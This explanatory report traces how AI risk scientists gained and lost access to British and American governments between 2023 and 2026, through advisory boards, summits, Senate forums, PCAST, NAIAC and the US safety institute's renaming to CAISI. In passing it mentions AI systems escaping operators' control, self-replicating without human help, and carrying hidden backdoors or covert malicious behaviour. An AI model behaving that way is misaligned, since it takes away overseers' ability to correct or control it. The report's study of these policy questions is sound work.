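# Access of AI risk scientists to governments after the political changes of 2025

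## What access did AI risk scientists have to governments before 2025?

Several of the researchers whose work made modern artificial intelligence possible now warn that it could do as much harm as a pandemic or a nuclear war. In 2023 and 2024, governments gave some of them advisory roles, called them to testify, hired their colleagues to work at new public institutes, and asked one to lead an international review of the evidence. In 2025 a new US administration took office, and the American and British institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names. The scientists' earlier access had differed a lot between London and Washington, which affects how much they lost after these changes.

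Three scientists come up repeatedly. Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun, and left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. Stuart Russell is a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley.

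AI risk scientists fear that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, will make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. They also fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct them. Shortly before the first AI summit in 2023, a speaker at Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, said that nobody yet knows "how to build an AI system that will behave as intended" and that companies racing one another may not put safety first. Many other AI researchers think the danger is remote, or that focusing on it distracts from harms AI already causes.

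### Access and influence

From here on, "outside AI risk scientist" means a researcher who studies severe risks from advanced AI and does not work for a company that builds frontier models. The distinction matters because company chiefs, who had businesses to protect, gave the same warning in 2023, sometimes in the same documents. Some researchers fit the definition for only part of their careers. Hinton qualifies only from May 2023, and Paul Christiano ran a team at OpenAI before he co-founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

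Access means a channel through which a scientist can present evidence to officials: an advisory seat, a staff post, a commissioned report, testimony or a meeting. Influence means a change in a government's decision that someone can trace to a scientist's advice. A government is receptive if its leaders already want the kind of advice a group of experts offers.

Access and influence should be counted separately because neither is reliable evidence of the other, and even a full record of meetings shows fairly little about influence. A scientist can testify for hours without changing anything. A receptive government may also invite scientists because of what it already plans to do, and their appointment then looks like influence even though the policy came first.

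### The open letters and who answered them

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the statement.

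Writing a letter does not require access to governments, but these letters were unusual because leaders replied. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, took less than two weeks to propose initiatives on global AI governance, and that he presented them as a direct response to the extinction statement. This is about as close to traceable influence as the period offers, though the result was a proposal and a speech.

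In the UK, access to the government came through AI companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), reports that the three chief executives who signed the statement met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, the same month. They discussed existential risk with him and argued that the UK could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. As recently as March, his government had published a white paper calling it premature to regulate foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind tools like ChatGPT.

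So British policy changed direction in about ten weeks. It is much harder to say why, because the letters, the executives, the popularity of ChatGPT and Sunak's wish for a global role after Brexit all pushed the same way at once. Ritchie and colleagues' history is also an insider's account, written from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that took part in these events.

### The UK taskforce that became an institute

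The British government set aside £100 million in spring 2023 for a taskforce on foundation models, originally to secure "sovereign capabilities" and spread the use of AI. Sunak then changed its focus to safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, to lead it. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary.

The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (September 2023) lists seven initial members of an advisory board. Two were outside AI risk scientists, Bengio and Christiano. Three came from the national security side of government: the director of GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other two were a senior doctor and Matt Clifford, who was organising the summit for Sunak. No serving executive of a frontier developer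 had a seat. The security framing, which treats AI risk mainly as a matter of cyberattack, weapons, crime and hostile states, was therefore present in the British effort well before the word "security" was added to its name.

Staff posts probably mattered more than the more visible advisory seats, because staff decide what to test and write the briefings. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science department employed only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce claimed that its team had over 50 years of combined frontier AI experience. It had hired Yarin Gal from Oxford as research director, and David Krueger from Cambridge was helping to scope its research. Other recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, and non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

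The taskforce also partnered with outside groups. ARC Evals, which tests whether models could copy themselves and operate without human help, was to assess risks just beyond the current frontier. Dan Hendrycks's team at the Center for AI Safety was to connect the taskforce with the wider scientific community. All of this work depended to some degree on the AI companies, which had promised the taskforce the deep access to models that testing required.

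In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that tests frontier models and studies their risks. It was the first such institute in the world. In 2024 AISI reported that it had over 30 technical researchers. Its three research directors included Gal and another academic, Chris Summerfield, and Bengio was still on its advisory board.

There is one small sign that this access changed a decision. The September progress report argued that without a neutral tester, AI companies would be "marking their own homework", and Sunak used the same phrase in a speech at the Royal Society shortly before the summit. The phrase is a common British idiom, so this is weak evidence, but the government did adopt public testing as policy. It did not adopt binding rules, and Sunak said in the same speech that the UK would not "rush to regulate". Labour won the 2024 election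 after promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it still had not introduced them in early 2025.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government chose the guests for the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Clifford said beforehand that the small venue would hold about 100 people. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he planned to split the places roughly among ministers, company chiefs, academics and civil society.

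The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance lists 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 from industry as guests. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), 20 of the 40 had American headquarters. The 46 include the Royal Society, Columbia University and the Algorithmic Justice League, which is known for its work on bias. Only about half a dozen of the 46 work mainly on severe AI risk, among them the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, although individual scientists also came through universities such as Berkeley and Montréal.

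On the first day of the AI Safety Summit, guests of all kinds sat together in roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* lists a session devoted to loss of control, a subject few governments had put on an official agenda before. Angela McLean, the UK's chief scientific adviser, chaired a discussion of what scientists could contribute and afterwards urged "epistemic modesty", Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reported.

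The second day produced the agreement on testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists the parties as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. It lists no universities or research non-profits, which is understandable because companies own the models and only governments can compel those companies to act. Still, it means that scientists helped describe the problem, but governments and companies made the agreement.

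The Bletchley summit had one lasting result for AI risk scientists. The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair the writing of what became the International AI Safety Report, with a panel of advisers from the participating countries. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, 28 governments backed the summit's declaration, including China and the United States, so the report began with an unusually wide official readership.

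South Korea and the UK hosted the follow-up summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government promised "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society in its *AI Seoul Summit programme*. Bengio's group had an interim version of the report ready, but the summit's main product was a set of voluntary commitments by companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, to write safety frameworks for their own frontier systems. China's government did not sign the Seoul declaration.

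### Biden's order and the US institute

President Joe Biden issued his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It required US developers to report training runs and safety tests to the federal government for systems more advanced than any that then existed. This was probably the strictest rule on frontier developers that either country adopted in the period, but it did not in itself give scientists access to government. Ritchie and colleagues do not trace the rule to any scientist's advice, so it cannot count as an example of scientists' influence, even though it required something many risk scientists wanted.

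The US AI Safety Institute began at about the same time as the British one, but with much less money. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. NIST also ran a consortium of outside members, which included universities, civil society groups and the companies whose models the institute was meant to test. The consortium was open to more people than a seven-person board, but presumably gave each of them less access.

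### The Senate's Insight Forums

Congress gave AI risk scientists more chances to speak than any other government body. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators, two Republicans and a Democrat, hosted nine closed sessions called AI Insight Forums. Their Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later reported that more than 150 experts had taken part.

One guest list for the opening Senate AI Insight Forum on 13 September 2023 has 31 names. Fifteen worked for technology companies, including Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google. Deborah Raji of Berkeley was the only university researcher. Bengio, Hinton and Russell were not there. Schumer called the group "balanced and diverse" in a speech quoted in Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) used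 a shorter list of 22 guests and put the share from big technology companies at around 60 per cent.

Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who runs the Future of Life Institute, attended the second forum, which was about innovation. He told FedScoop afterwards that he had found "a great unwillingness to discuss large-scale risks", that he was the only guest who really raised them, and that another speaker had said the group should not talk about them. This is the account of a single participant, who is also a campaigner, and the hosts had reserved a later session for catastrophic risks.

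Schumer's eighth forum, on 6 December, is the best example of what access in Washington could involve. The seventeen attendees included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on loss of control. Schumer opened by giving everyone thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", slang for their estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Bourgon was encouraged that senators took the subject seriously enough to ask. Russell rejected the question because he thought the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He also told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly the ones with money at stake, and that he was a little surprised the senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk.

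Miller's attendance records show that more than 65 senators attended the first forum, but only two besides the hosts attended any part of the eighth.

The working group's resulting roadmap calls for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation. On risk, it recommends that companies test their systems, supports funding for the US AI Safety Institute, and suggests that committees develop a framework for deciding when testing before release should be compulsory. It also calls on committees to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks, and to assess how likely and how dangerous it is. Someone at the meetings evidently got severe risk into the roadmap. But the roadmap mostly leaves that question to committees, so it contains no decision on severe risk that could be traced to anyone.

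### Six hearings on oversight

Formal hearings are easier to study because they leave transcripts. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then coded the testimony for recurring themes, statement by statement. Most of the coded passages were about three lines long.

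She found that industry witnesses argued, and senators agreed, that AI promises enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve American values. In her view, these ideas made strict regulation look futile or unpatriotic. Senators also tended to drop witnesses' caveats. Altman said that his tools might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

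Her table lists 21 witnesses, eight of them purely from industry. That is a large share, but well short of her claim that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Her text also gives a different count, with industry making up ten of sixteen participants. The table's industry total rises to 13 if it includes everyone with a past or partial industry label, such as Bengio, whom she classes as both academia and industry.

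The direction of influence is even less certain. Leach argues that senators adopted industry's framings. One of her examples is the claim that the genie is out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker said this at the first hearing and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said it at the third. The senators may well have held these ideas before the hearings. Outside scientists also helped spread them, as when Russell told the subcommittee that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

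Her transcripts contain a very clear case of access without influence. Outside risk scientists got their best panel anywhere in Congress at the second hearing, where Bengio and Russell appeared with only one executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both scientists had signed the pause letter. Blumenthal told the hearing that some experts wanted a pause but "I don't think it's going to happen", because the industry was in a gold rush.

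### Did officials defer to experts?

Fisher and Severini, both at Georgetown University, argue that policy leaders trying to make sense of AI have often deferred too readily to an "expert community" in which computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers overlap. They grant that leaders have sensible reasons for relying on it, since any effective rule needs the companies' cooperation and most politicians and voters understand the technology poorly.

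Fisher and Severini object that Guterres treated the extinction statement as the field's shared view, when experts disagreed about whether AGI would be a catastrophe or a blessing and, more basically, about whether AI was heading towards anything so transformative. Technical skill helps less than it seems to in settling this, because people who know how today's systems work can still say little for certain about hypothetical future ones. The disagreement depends on assumptions about history, about how far ahead anyone can predict a technology and whether rapid progress continues or levels off. Hinton himself has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry partly to being "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini conclude that governments should broaden whom they count as an expert.

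The point about disagreement seems right. The claim of deference fits leaders' statements much better than their actions. Sunak declined to regulate, and Blumenthal dismissed the idea of a pause. Fisher and Severini themselves quote contrary testimony from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told Congress that policy discussions often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy.

If company executives and independent scientists count as one group of experts, a government can meet only three executives and truthfully say it has consulted the experts.

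### The baseline

Outside AI risk scientists had the most access to governments in 2024. In Britain, Bengio had a seat on the AI Safety Institute's board, academics held research posts inside the institute, and the government had commissioned a report with an international mandate. In the United States, scientists testified, were invited to forums, and had whatever access the NIST consortium gave its members. Most of the American access was limited to single afternoons, at the discretion of whoever chaired the session.

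| Channel | Outside AI risk scientists | Company side |
|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce advisory board, September 2023 | 2 of 7 | None from a frontier developer |
| First Insight Forum, September 2023 | 0 of 31 | 15 |
| Bletchley guest list, November 2023 | About 6 specialist bodies, plus some university scientists | 40 bodies |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | 0 | 10 |
| Eighth Insight Forum, December 2023 | 3 of 17 | 6, counting investors |
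| Six Senate hearings, 2023–2024 | 2 of 21, or a few more if former company staff count | 8 |

Before 2025, executives outnumbered outside risk scientists by two to one at the forum on catastrophic risk and by about four to one across the hearings. The forum that most senators attended had fifteen executives and no outside risk scientists. The British advisory board was the only clear exception. These figures exclude meetings without a published guest list, such as one in May 2023 where three company chiefs urged Sunak to lead a summit.

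## Which White House and advisory channels did scientists lose after January 2025?

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order that month. By mid-March his administration had dismissed the members of a federal board on AI safety and then abolished the board. A second AI committee still exists in law, but it is unclear whether it has any members. The president's science council had no appointed members for fourteen months. Trump then named thirteen, twelve of whom were technology executives or investors.

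Going by the membership lists, the removals after January 2025 were closer to a purge of advisers in general than of AI risk scientists in particular. Risk scientists lost few seats because they had held few.

### The 2023 executive order

Biden's AI order had placed over 100 requirements on federal agencies, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Trump's executive order 14148 rescinded Biden's order, which also removed the basis for requiring AI developers to report training runs and safety tests.

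The order had never given outside scientists their own channel, so the harm to them was probably indirect. When officials receive fewer test results, they have less to show advisers, and government scientists have less to analyse.

A second order, signed on 23 January, called for an AI action plan and for new rules on how agencies use and buy AI. The White House budget office had replaced both sets of Biden's rules by April.

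### A safety board made up mostly of executives

The loss of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board was smaller than its name suggests, because frontier models were not its main business. The Department of Homeland Security (2024) created it under Biden's order to advise on how critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telecommunications, could use AI securely, though it could also discuss "emergent risks".

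Federal News Network published the names of all 22 members in 2024, and none was an outside AI risk scientist. Thirteen ran companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. Three held public office. Five came from civil society, mostly civil rights and technology policy groups. The only university scientist was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, known for her work on computer vision.

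The Department of Homeland Security closed its AI board in two steps. On 20 January 2025 the department's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of its advisory committees. His memo, which Reuters saw, cited a "commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources" and a focus on national security. Then the department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the AI board and seven other bodies from 7 March. The notice cites a presidential order on shrinking the bureaucracy and the department's best interest, but makes no argument about AI.

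The dismissals were so broad that AI risk is unlikely to have been the target. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, protested in a letter on 29 January and attached a list of the affected committees, which included those advising on towing safety, school safety and piloting ships on the Great Lakes. Peters accepted that every president may choose his own advisers, but he objected that nobody had lined up replacements and that the dismissals had disrupted an inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against telecommunications companies.

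Scientists in other fields did lose access. The March list includes the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Advisory Committee and its committee on data privacy. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a Columbia University computer scientist who had worked with both called the January dismissals dangerous and predicted that the new committees would tell Trump what he wanted to hear. The AI board, however, got no new members.

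### The committee that Congress requires

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which the Commerce Department runs through NIST, advises the president and the White House's AI office. Commerce also cut committees in early 2025. A June 2025 Federal Register notice lists 14 that it had closed, on subjects from the census to marine fisheries, but NAIAC is not among them. The 14 were discretionary, whereas federal law requires the commerce secretary to establish NAIAC, so abolishing it would take an act of Congress.

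NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists the committee's first members, whom Commerce appointed in April 2022. Twelve worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and another ran a software trade association. Seven were academics, in fields such as computer science, law and psychology, but none of them was known mainly for research on severe risk. The member closest to the debate on severe risk was Jack Clark, who does not count as an outside scientist because he works at Anthropic, which he co-founded.

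NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive of the committee's publications, lists findings and recommendations on AI safety from May 2024. The committee's fate matters more to risk scientists than the Homeland Security board's, because the committee at least gave them interested readers with a mandate to advise the president.

NAIAC also tried to keep its access. On 28 January 2025 its members voted for a draft report to the new administration (Akin, *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues*, 2025). In the draft, NAIAC (2025) presents its proposals as ways to strengthen American competitiveness and cites Trump's first-term orders on AI throughout. The committee even credits him with signing the law that created it, although Congress passed that law over his veto. Under the heading of American leadership, it asks him to increase funding for NIST and the US AI Safety Institute so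 that they can evaluate AI and advance "the science of AI safety".

Miriam Vogel, who chaired the committee, told FedScoop that she hoped the report would start a dialogue. By then the links to members' biographies on the committee's website led to the White House home page. Members serve three-year terms, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, so the first appointments were due to expire in April 2025 anyway. That month NIST invited nominations for its committees, including NAIAC, in the Federal Register (2025).

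In July 2026, NIST was still inviting nominations to its National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) but had no meetings scheduled. It asked anyone who wanted the membership list to send an email, so it was unclear whether the committee had any members. Either way, with no meetings planned, the committee gave scientists little access to the president.

### PCAST before and after

GAO identified ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work. Most consist of government officials. Only two, NAIAC and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), are councils of outsiders whose job is to advise the president.

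Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in January 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), the council would have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government. Its co-chairs were to be the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and his "A.I. and Crypto Czar", the technology investor David Sacks.

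The first 13 members joined Trump's new science panel on 25 March 2026. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Larry Ellison of Oracle, the investor Marc Andreessen, and Jensen Huang. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* counted at least nine billionaires. The only academic is John Martinis of the University of California, Santa Barbara, according to the trade magazine R&D World. He won a Nobel Prize for quantum physics and helped build Google's quantum computers before joining two start-ups.

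Under Biden, 20 of PCAST's 30 members belonged to the National Academies, which elect leading American scientists, engineers and doctors. That figure is not directly comparable with the one academic in 13 on Trump's council, because executives can also belong to the Academies. The National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists three of the new appointees, Brin, Huang and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, as members of its engineering academy. By this measure, the share fell from two-thirds to roughly a quarter, which is still a large drop, but the one academic is not the only person on Trump's council with technical standing.

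Both figures also show little about AI risk, since a council can have 20 Academy members and none who studies frontier models. University scientists clearly lost representation on PCAST, but it is much less clear whether AI risk scientists lost any seats there. They probably lost a more sympathetic audience, since researchers are used to weighing evidence that has no commercial use.

Two company chiefs, Huang and Su, lost their seats on the Homeland Security board in January 2025 and gained seats on PCAST fourteen months later. Neither Li nor any of the board's civil society members got a PCAST seat.

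Six of the first seven members Trump named to his previous PCAST, in 2019, also worked for companies, the American Institute of Physics reported. Officials promised then that several more academics would follow. Deborah Stine, who ran the council's staff under Barack Obama, told Science that PCASTs typically reflect the priorities of the president who appoints them. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, said nearly every member of the new council has a direct financial stake in the policies it advises on.

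More academics could still join the council. Ars Technica's *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* (2026) counted nine seats still vacant in March 2026, after the co-chairs had taken theirs. In late October the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) still described the appointment of "the first members", and no announcement of others has been found. This is weak evidence that the membership had not changed.

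### The administration's reasons

The stated reasons for closing committees were waste and bureaucracy, while the reasons for choosing new advisers were mostly about economic competition. The White House said in January 2025 that PCAST would "spearhead American innovation and competitiveness". In a March 2026 announcement quoted by Ars Technica, it said the council would focus on what emerging technologies mean for American workers. A panel of technology executives is a defensible choice for those goals because they know how companies build and sell the technology, though they also stand to profit from their advice.

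Kratsios was consistent about his priorities. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in 2025, he predicted that the biggest changes would come from the uses people find for frontier models. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), he told a House science subcommittee in January 2026 that the administration's AI plan came down to removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. He did not include severe risk in that list, although the plan itself contains some discussion of it.

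Kratsios was also the only witness, so the subcommittee heard from no one outside the administration that day as it considered the future of the National AI Initiative Act, the law that requires NAIAC to exist. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's charter for the hearing, says the committee wanted to prepare for renewing the act.

### The Action Plan as a test

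The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is a reasonable test of whether scientists need direct access to government to influence American policy. If they do, their ideas should be absent from the plan. Its tone is what the new appointments would suggest. The opening lines, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces, describe a race for "global dominance" and compare it to the space race.

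The White House invited public comments before writing the plan. NAIAC had suggested doing so in its January draft, but that is little evidence that NAIAC influenced the decision. Governments routinely consult the public, and NAIAC had suggested the call for a different purpose, a national strategy it wanted to call "AI for the American People".

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was among those that replied to the open consultation. Its president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, had been one of the 22 members of the Homeland Security board until January. Like NAIAC, CDT (2025) made its case in the administration's own terms. It argued that valid and reliable AI systems earn trust, which speeds up adoption and innovation, and noted that both parties in Congress had endorsed similar principles.

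An open consultation is about the weakest form of access. Any risk scientist could submit evidence to officials through one, but officials do not have to answer, and the scientist cannot correct a misunderstanding or learn which argument worked.

The resulting plan nevertheless has a section on interpretability, control and robustness, which AI safety researchers have worked on for years. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Control means keeping a model from causing harm even if nobody can be sure it is trustworthy. Robustness means that a system behaves reliably under unfamiliar or hostile conditions. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the plan calls for a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to seek breakthroughs in all three. It also recommends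 a hackathon to look for vulnerabilities in AI systems.

The AI Action Plan has a separate section on evaluation. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reported that the plan recommends guidelines for agencies that test their own AI systems and proposes that the NIST consortium develop new ways of measuring AI. Under the plan, the government would also test frontier models for national security risks. The renamed US institute is responsible for much of this work.

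Groups that wanted a stronger policy on severe risk were fairly pleased with the AI Action Plan. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed its passages on interpretability, evaluation and standards. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the plan in the group's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* as "increasing oversight of AI systems while maintaining a hands-off approach" to firm rules. But the group opposed the plan's instruction that agencies withhold AI-related funding from states that regulate AI.

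Some ideas from safety research survived the loss of advisory seats, but it is much harder to show that scientists' advice was the reason. The best evidence comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that had argued for federal work on interpretability and later recognised proposals in the plan that "echo" earlier ones. But the Federation was judging its own influence, and a resemblance between proposals doesn't show that one led to the other. The military also has its own reasons to want systems it can understand. The plan justifies the DARPA programme by the difficulty of using unpredictable AI in high-stakes national security work, and military officials could have recognised that difficulty without reading AI safety research.

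The ideas that survived were research programmes, voluntary standards and government testing, which place few burdens on companies. The reporting duty, which did burden them, ended with Biden's order. It looks as though receptive officials accepted the parts of the safety agenda that suited the security framing, and did not have to be persuaded that AI could escape human control.

Many of the plan's 103 recommendations had also not been fully carried out by August 2026, when the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, checked them all against public records. The center judged seven complete and 54 partly implemented, with work under way on nine. It could not verify progress on the other 33.

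Model evaluation was among the areas that had advanced. The US institute had published tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. All three models are Chinese, so this work served competition with China as well as safety. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the results.

Its review reports no progress on the interpretability programme. On biosecurity, it found no new mechanism for enforcing the rules on screening synthetic DNA orders, which are meant to stop customers from buying the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen. It also found no sign of the promised system for DNA suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers. Some of this work may be secret. If not, two of the proposals closest to risk scientists' concerns remained mostly unimplemented a year after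 the plan appeared.

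## What happened to scientists' access when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed?

The US AI Safety Institute continued to operate after Biden's AI order was revoked. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and outside AI risk scientists could still take jobs there and join its research consortium. Their clearest loss of access came a year later, when White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its test results, a decision that had little to do with the renaming.

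### The months before the new name

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced in February 2025 that she would step down. Reuters reported that none of the institute's staff would join Vice President JD Vance at that month's AI summit in Paris. NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* treated both as signs that the administration had been planning for a while to reform the institute. The staff's absence from the summit is the better sign, since many officials leave when the presidency changes hands.

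Also in February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The institute was still testing frontier models in the summer of 2026, although Fortune (2025) had written that it seemed "effectively done for".

The first change aimed at outside researchers came in March 2025. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a Wired article, NIST sent the institute's research partners a new agreement. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped the development of tools for labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from.

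NIST had removed a phrase from a list of skills without banning AI safety as a subject, so B&T, an Australian trade magazine, overstated the change when it described it as an instruction to avoid considering AI safety. Researchers on bias and misinformation lost more, because NIST removed actual work in their fields.

### Lutnick's statement

Lutnick announced the new name, CAISI, on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The complaint was odd, since the institute wrote guidelines and tested models that companies had volunteered. The only regulation mentioned in CAISI's new list of tasks is "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology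 by other governments, which the centre was to guard against.

CAISI's remit still included several risks, among them most of those in the security framing. It was to lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", and the department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It was also to look for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour in the AI systems of hostile states.

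The department's list of example risks does not include loss of control. The words "such as" allowed for other risks, but "demonstrable" probably made loss of control harder to include. A tester can show that a model helps people write malware, but in 2025 loss of control was mostly a forecast about future systems. Still, methods for finding hidden behaviour in a Chinese model should also work on an American one, so a researcher worried about loss of control could do useful work by testing Chinese models for it.

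NIST (2024) had given the institute a broader purpose, "to advance the science of AI safety" and to address the risks of advanced systems. By March 2026, slides from NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: supporting the adoption of AI across the US economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Of these, only secure deployment leaves much room for considering whether American models might themselves be dangerous.

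The department also made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. A week later, NIST's acting director repeated the phrase to the agency's outside advisers in *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025). This lowered scientists' status but perhaps changed little in practice, because the institute had always needed the companies' permission to test their models. The department also told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with "evaluators" as well as developers, so independent testing groups could gain formal access if CAISI chose to sign agreements with them.

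### Joining the consortium and working on drafts

The consortium was the part of the institute's work that any research group could ask to join. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked for expertise in fields including AI safety, fairness and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and promised that the work would be "open and transparent".

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) records over 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024. NIST then stopped accepting new ones and had not reopened applications when it last updated the page in June 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that membership had grown from about 200 organisations to about 280, but that NIST had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, despite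 the promise of openness. It is therefore hard to say what a scientist who joined in 2024 got from membership.

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. It planned six task groups on subjects such as evaluation methods and technical standards, including an earlier group on chemical and biological security that it was restarting. NIST said in its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026 that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that little had happened for some time. Access to the consortium improved for organisations that had missed the 2024 deadline.

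By October 2026 NIST had removed AI safety, red teaming, fairness, and trustworthy and responsible AI from the expertise it asks consortium members for. It still asks for governance, interpretability and evaluation methods, and has added "security vulnerabilities". An interpretability group fits about as well as it did in 2023, and a red team could probably apply too if it called its work security testing. NIST has also dropped the promise of open and transparent work, and says that members will receive the complete list of the consortium's activities.

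Only organisations can join NIST's rebranded AI safety group, and each must name every person who takes part, even informally. The ban on individuals is probably not new, since NIST's 2023 invitation was also for organisations. Foreign organisations are eligible, so Bengio's institute in Montréal could apply, but a retired scientist could not join alone. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), which appears to be an automated summary of the official notice, adds that NIST alone will decide who joins any research groups on national security.

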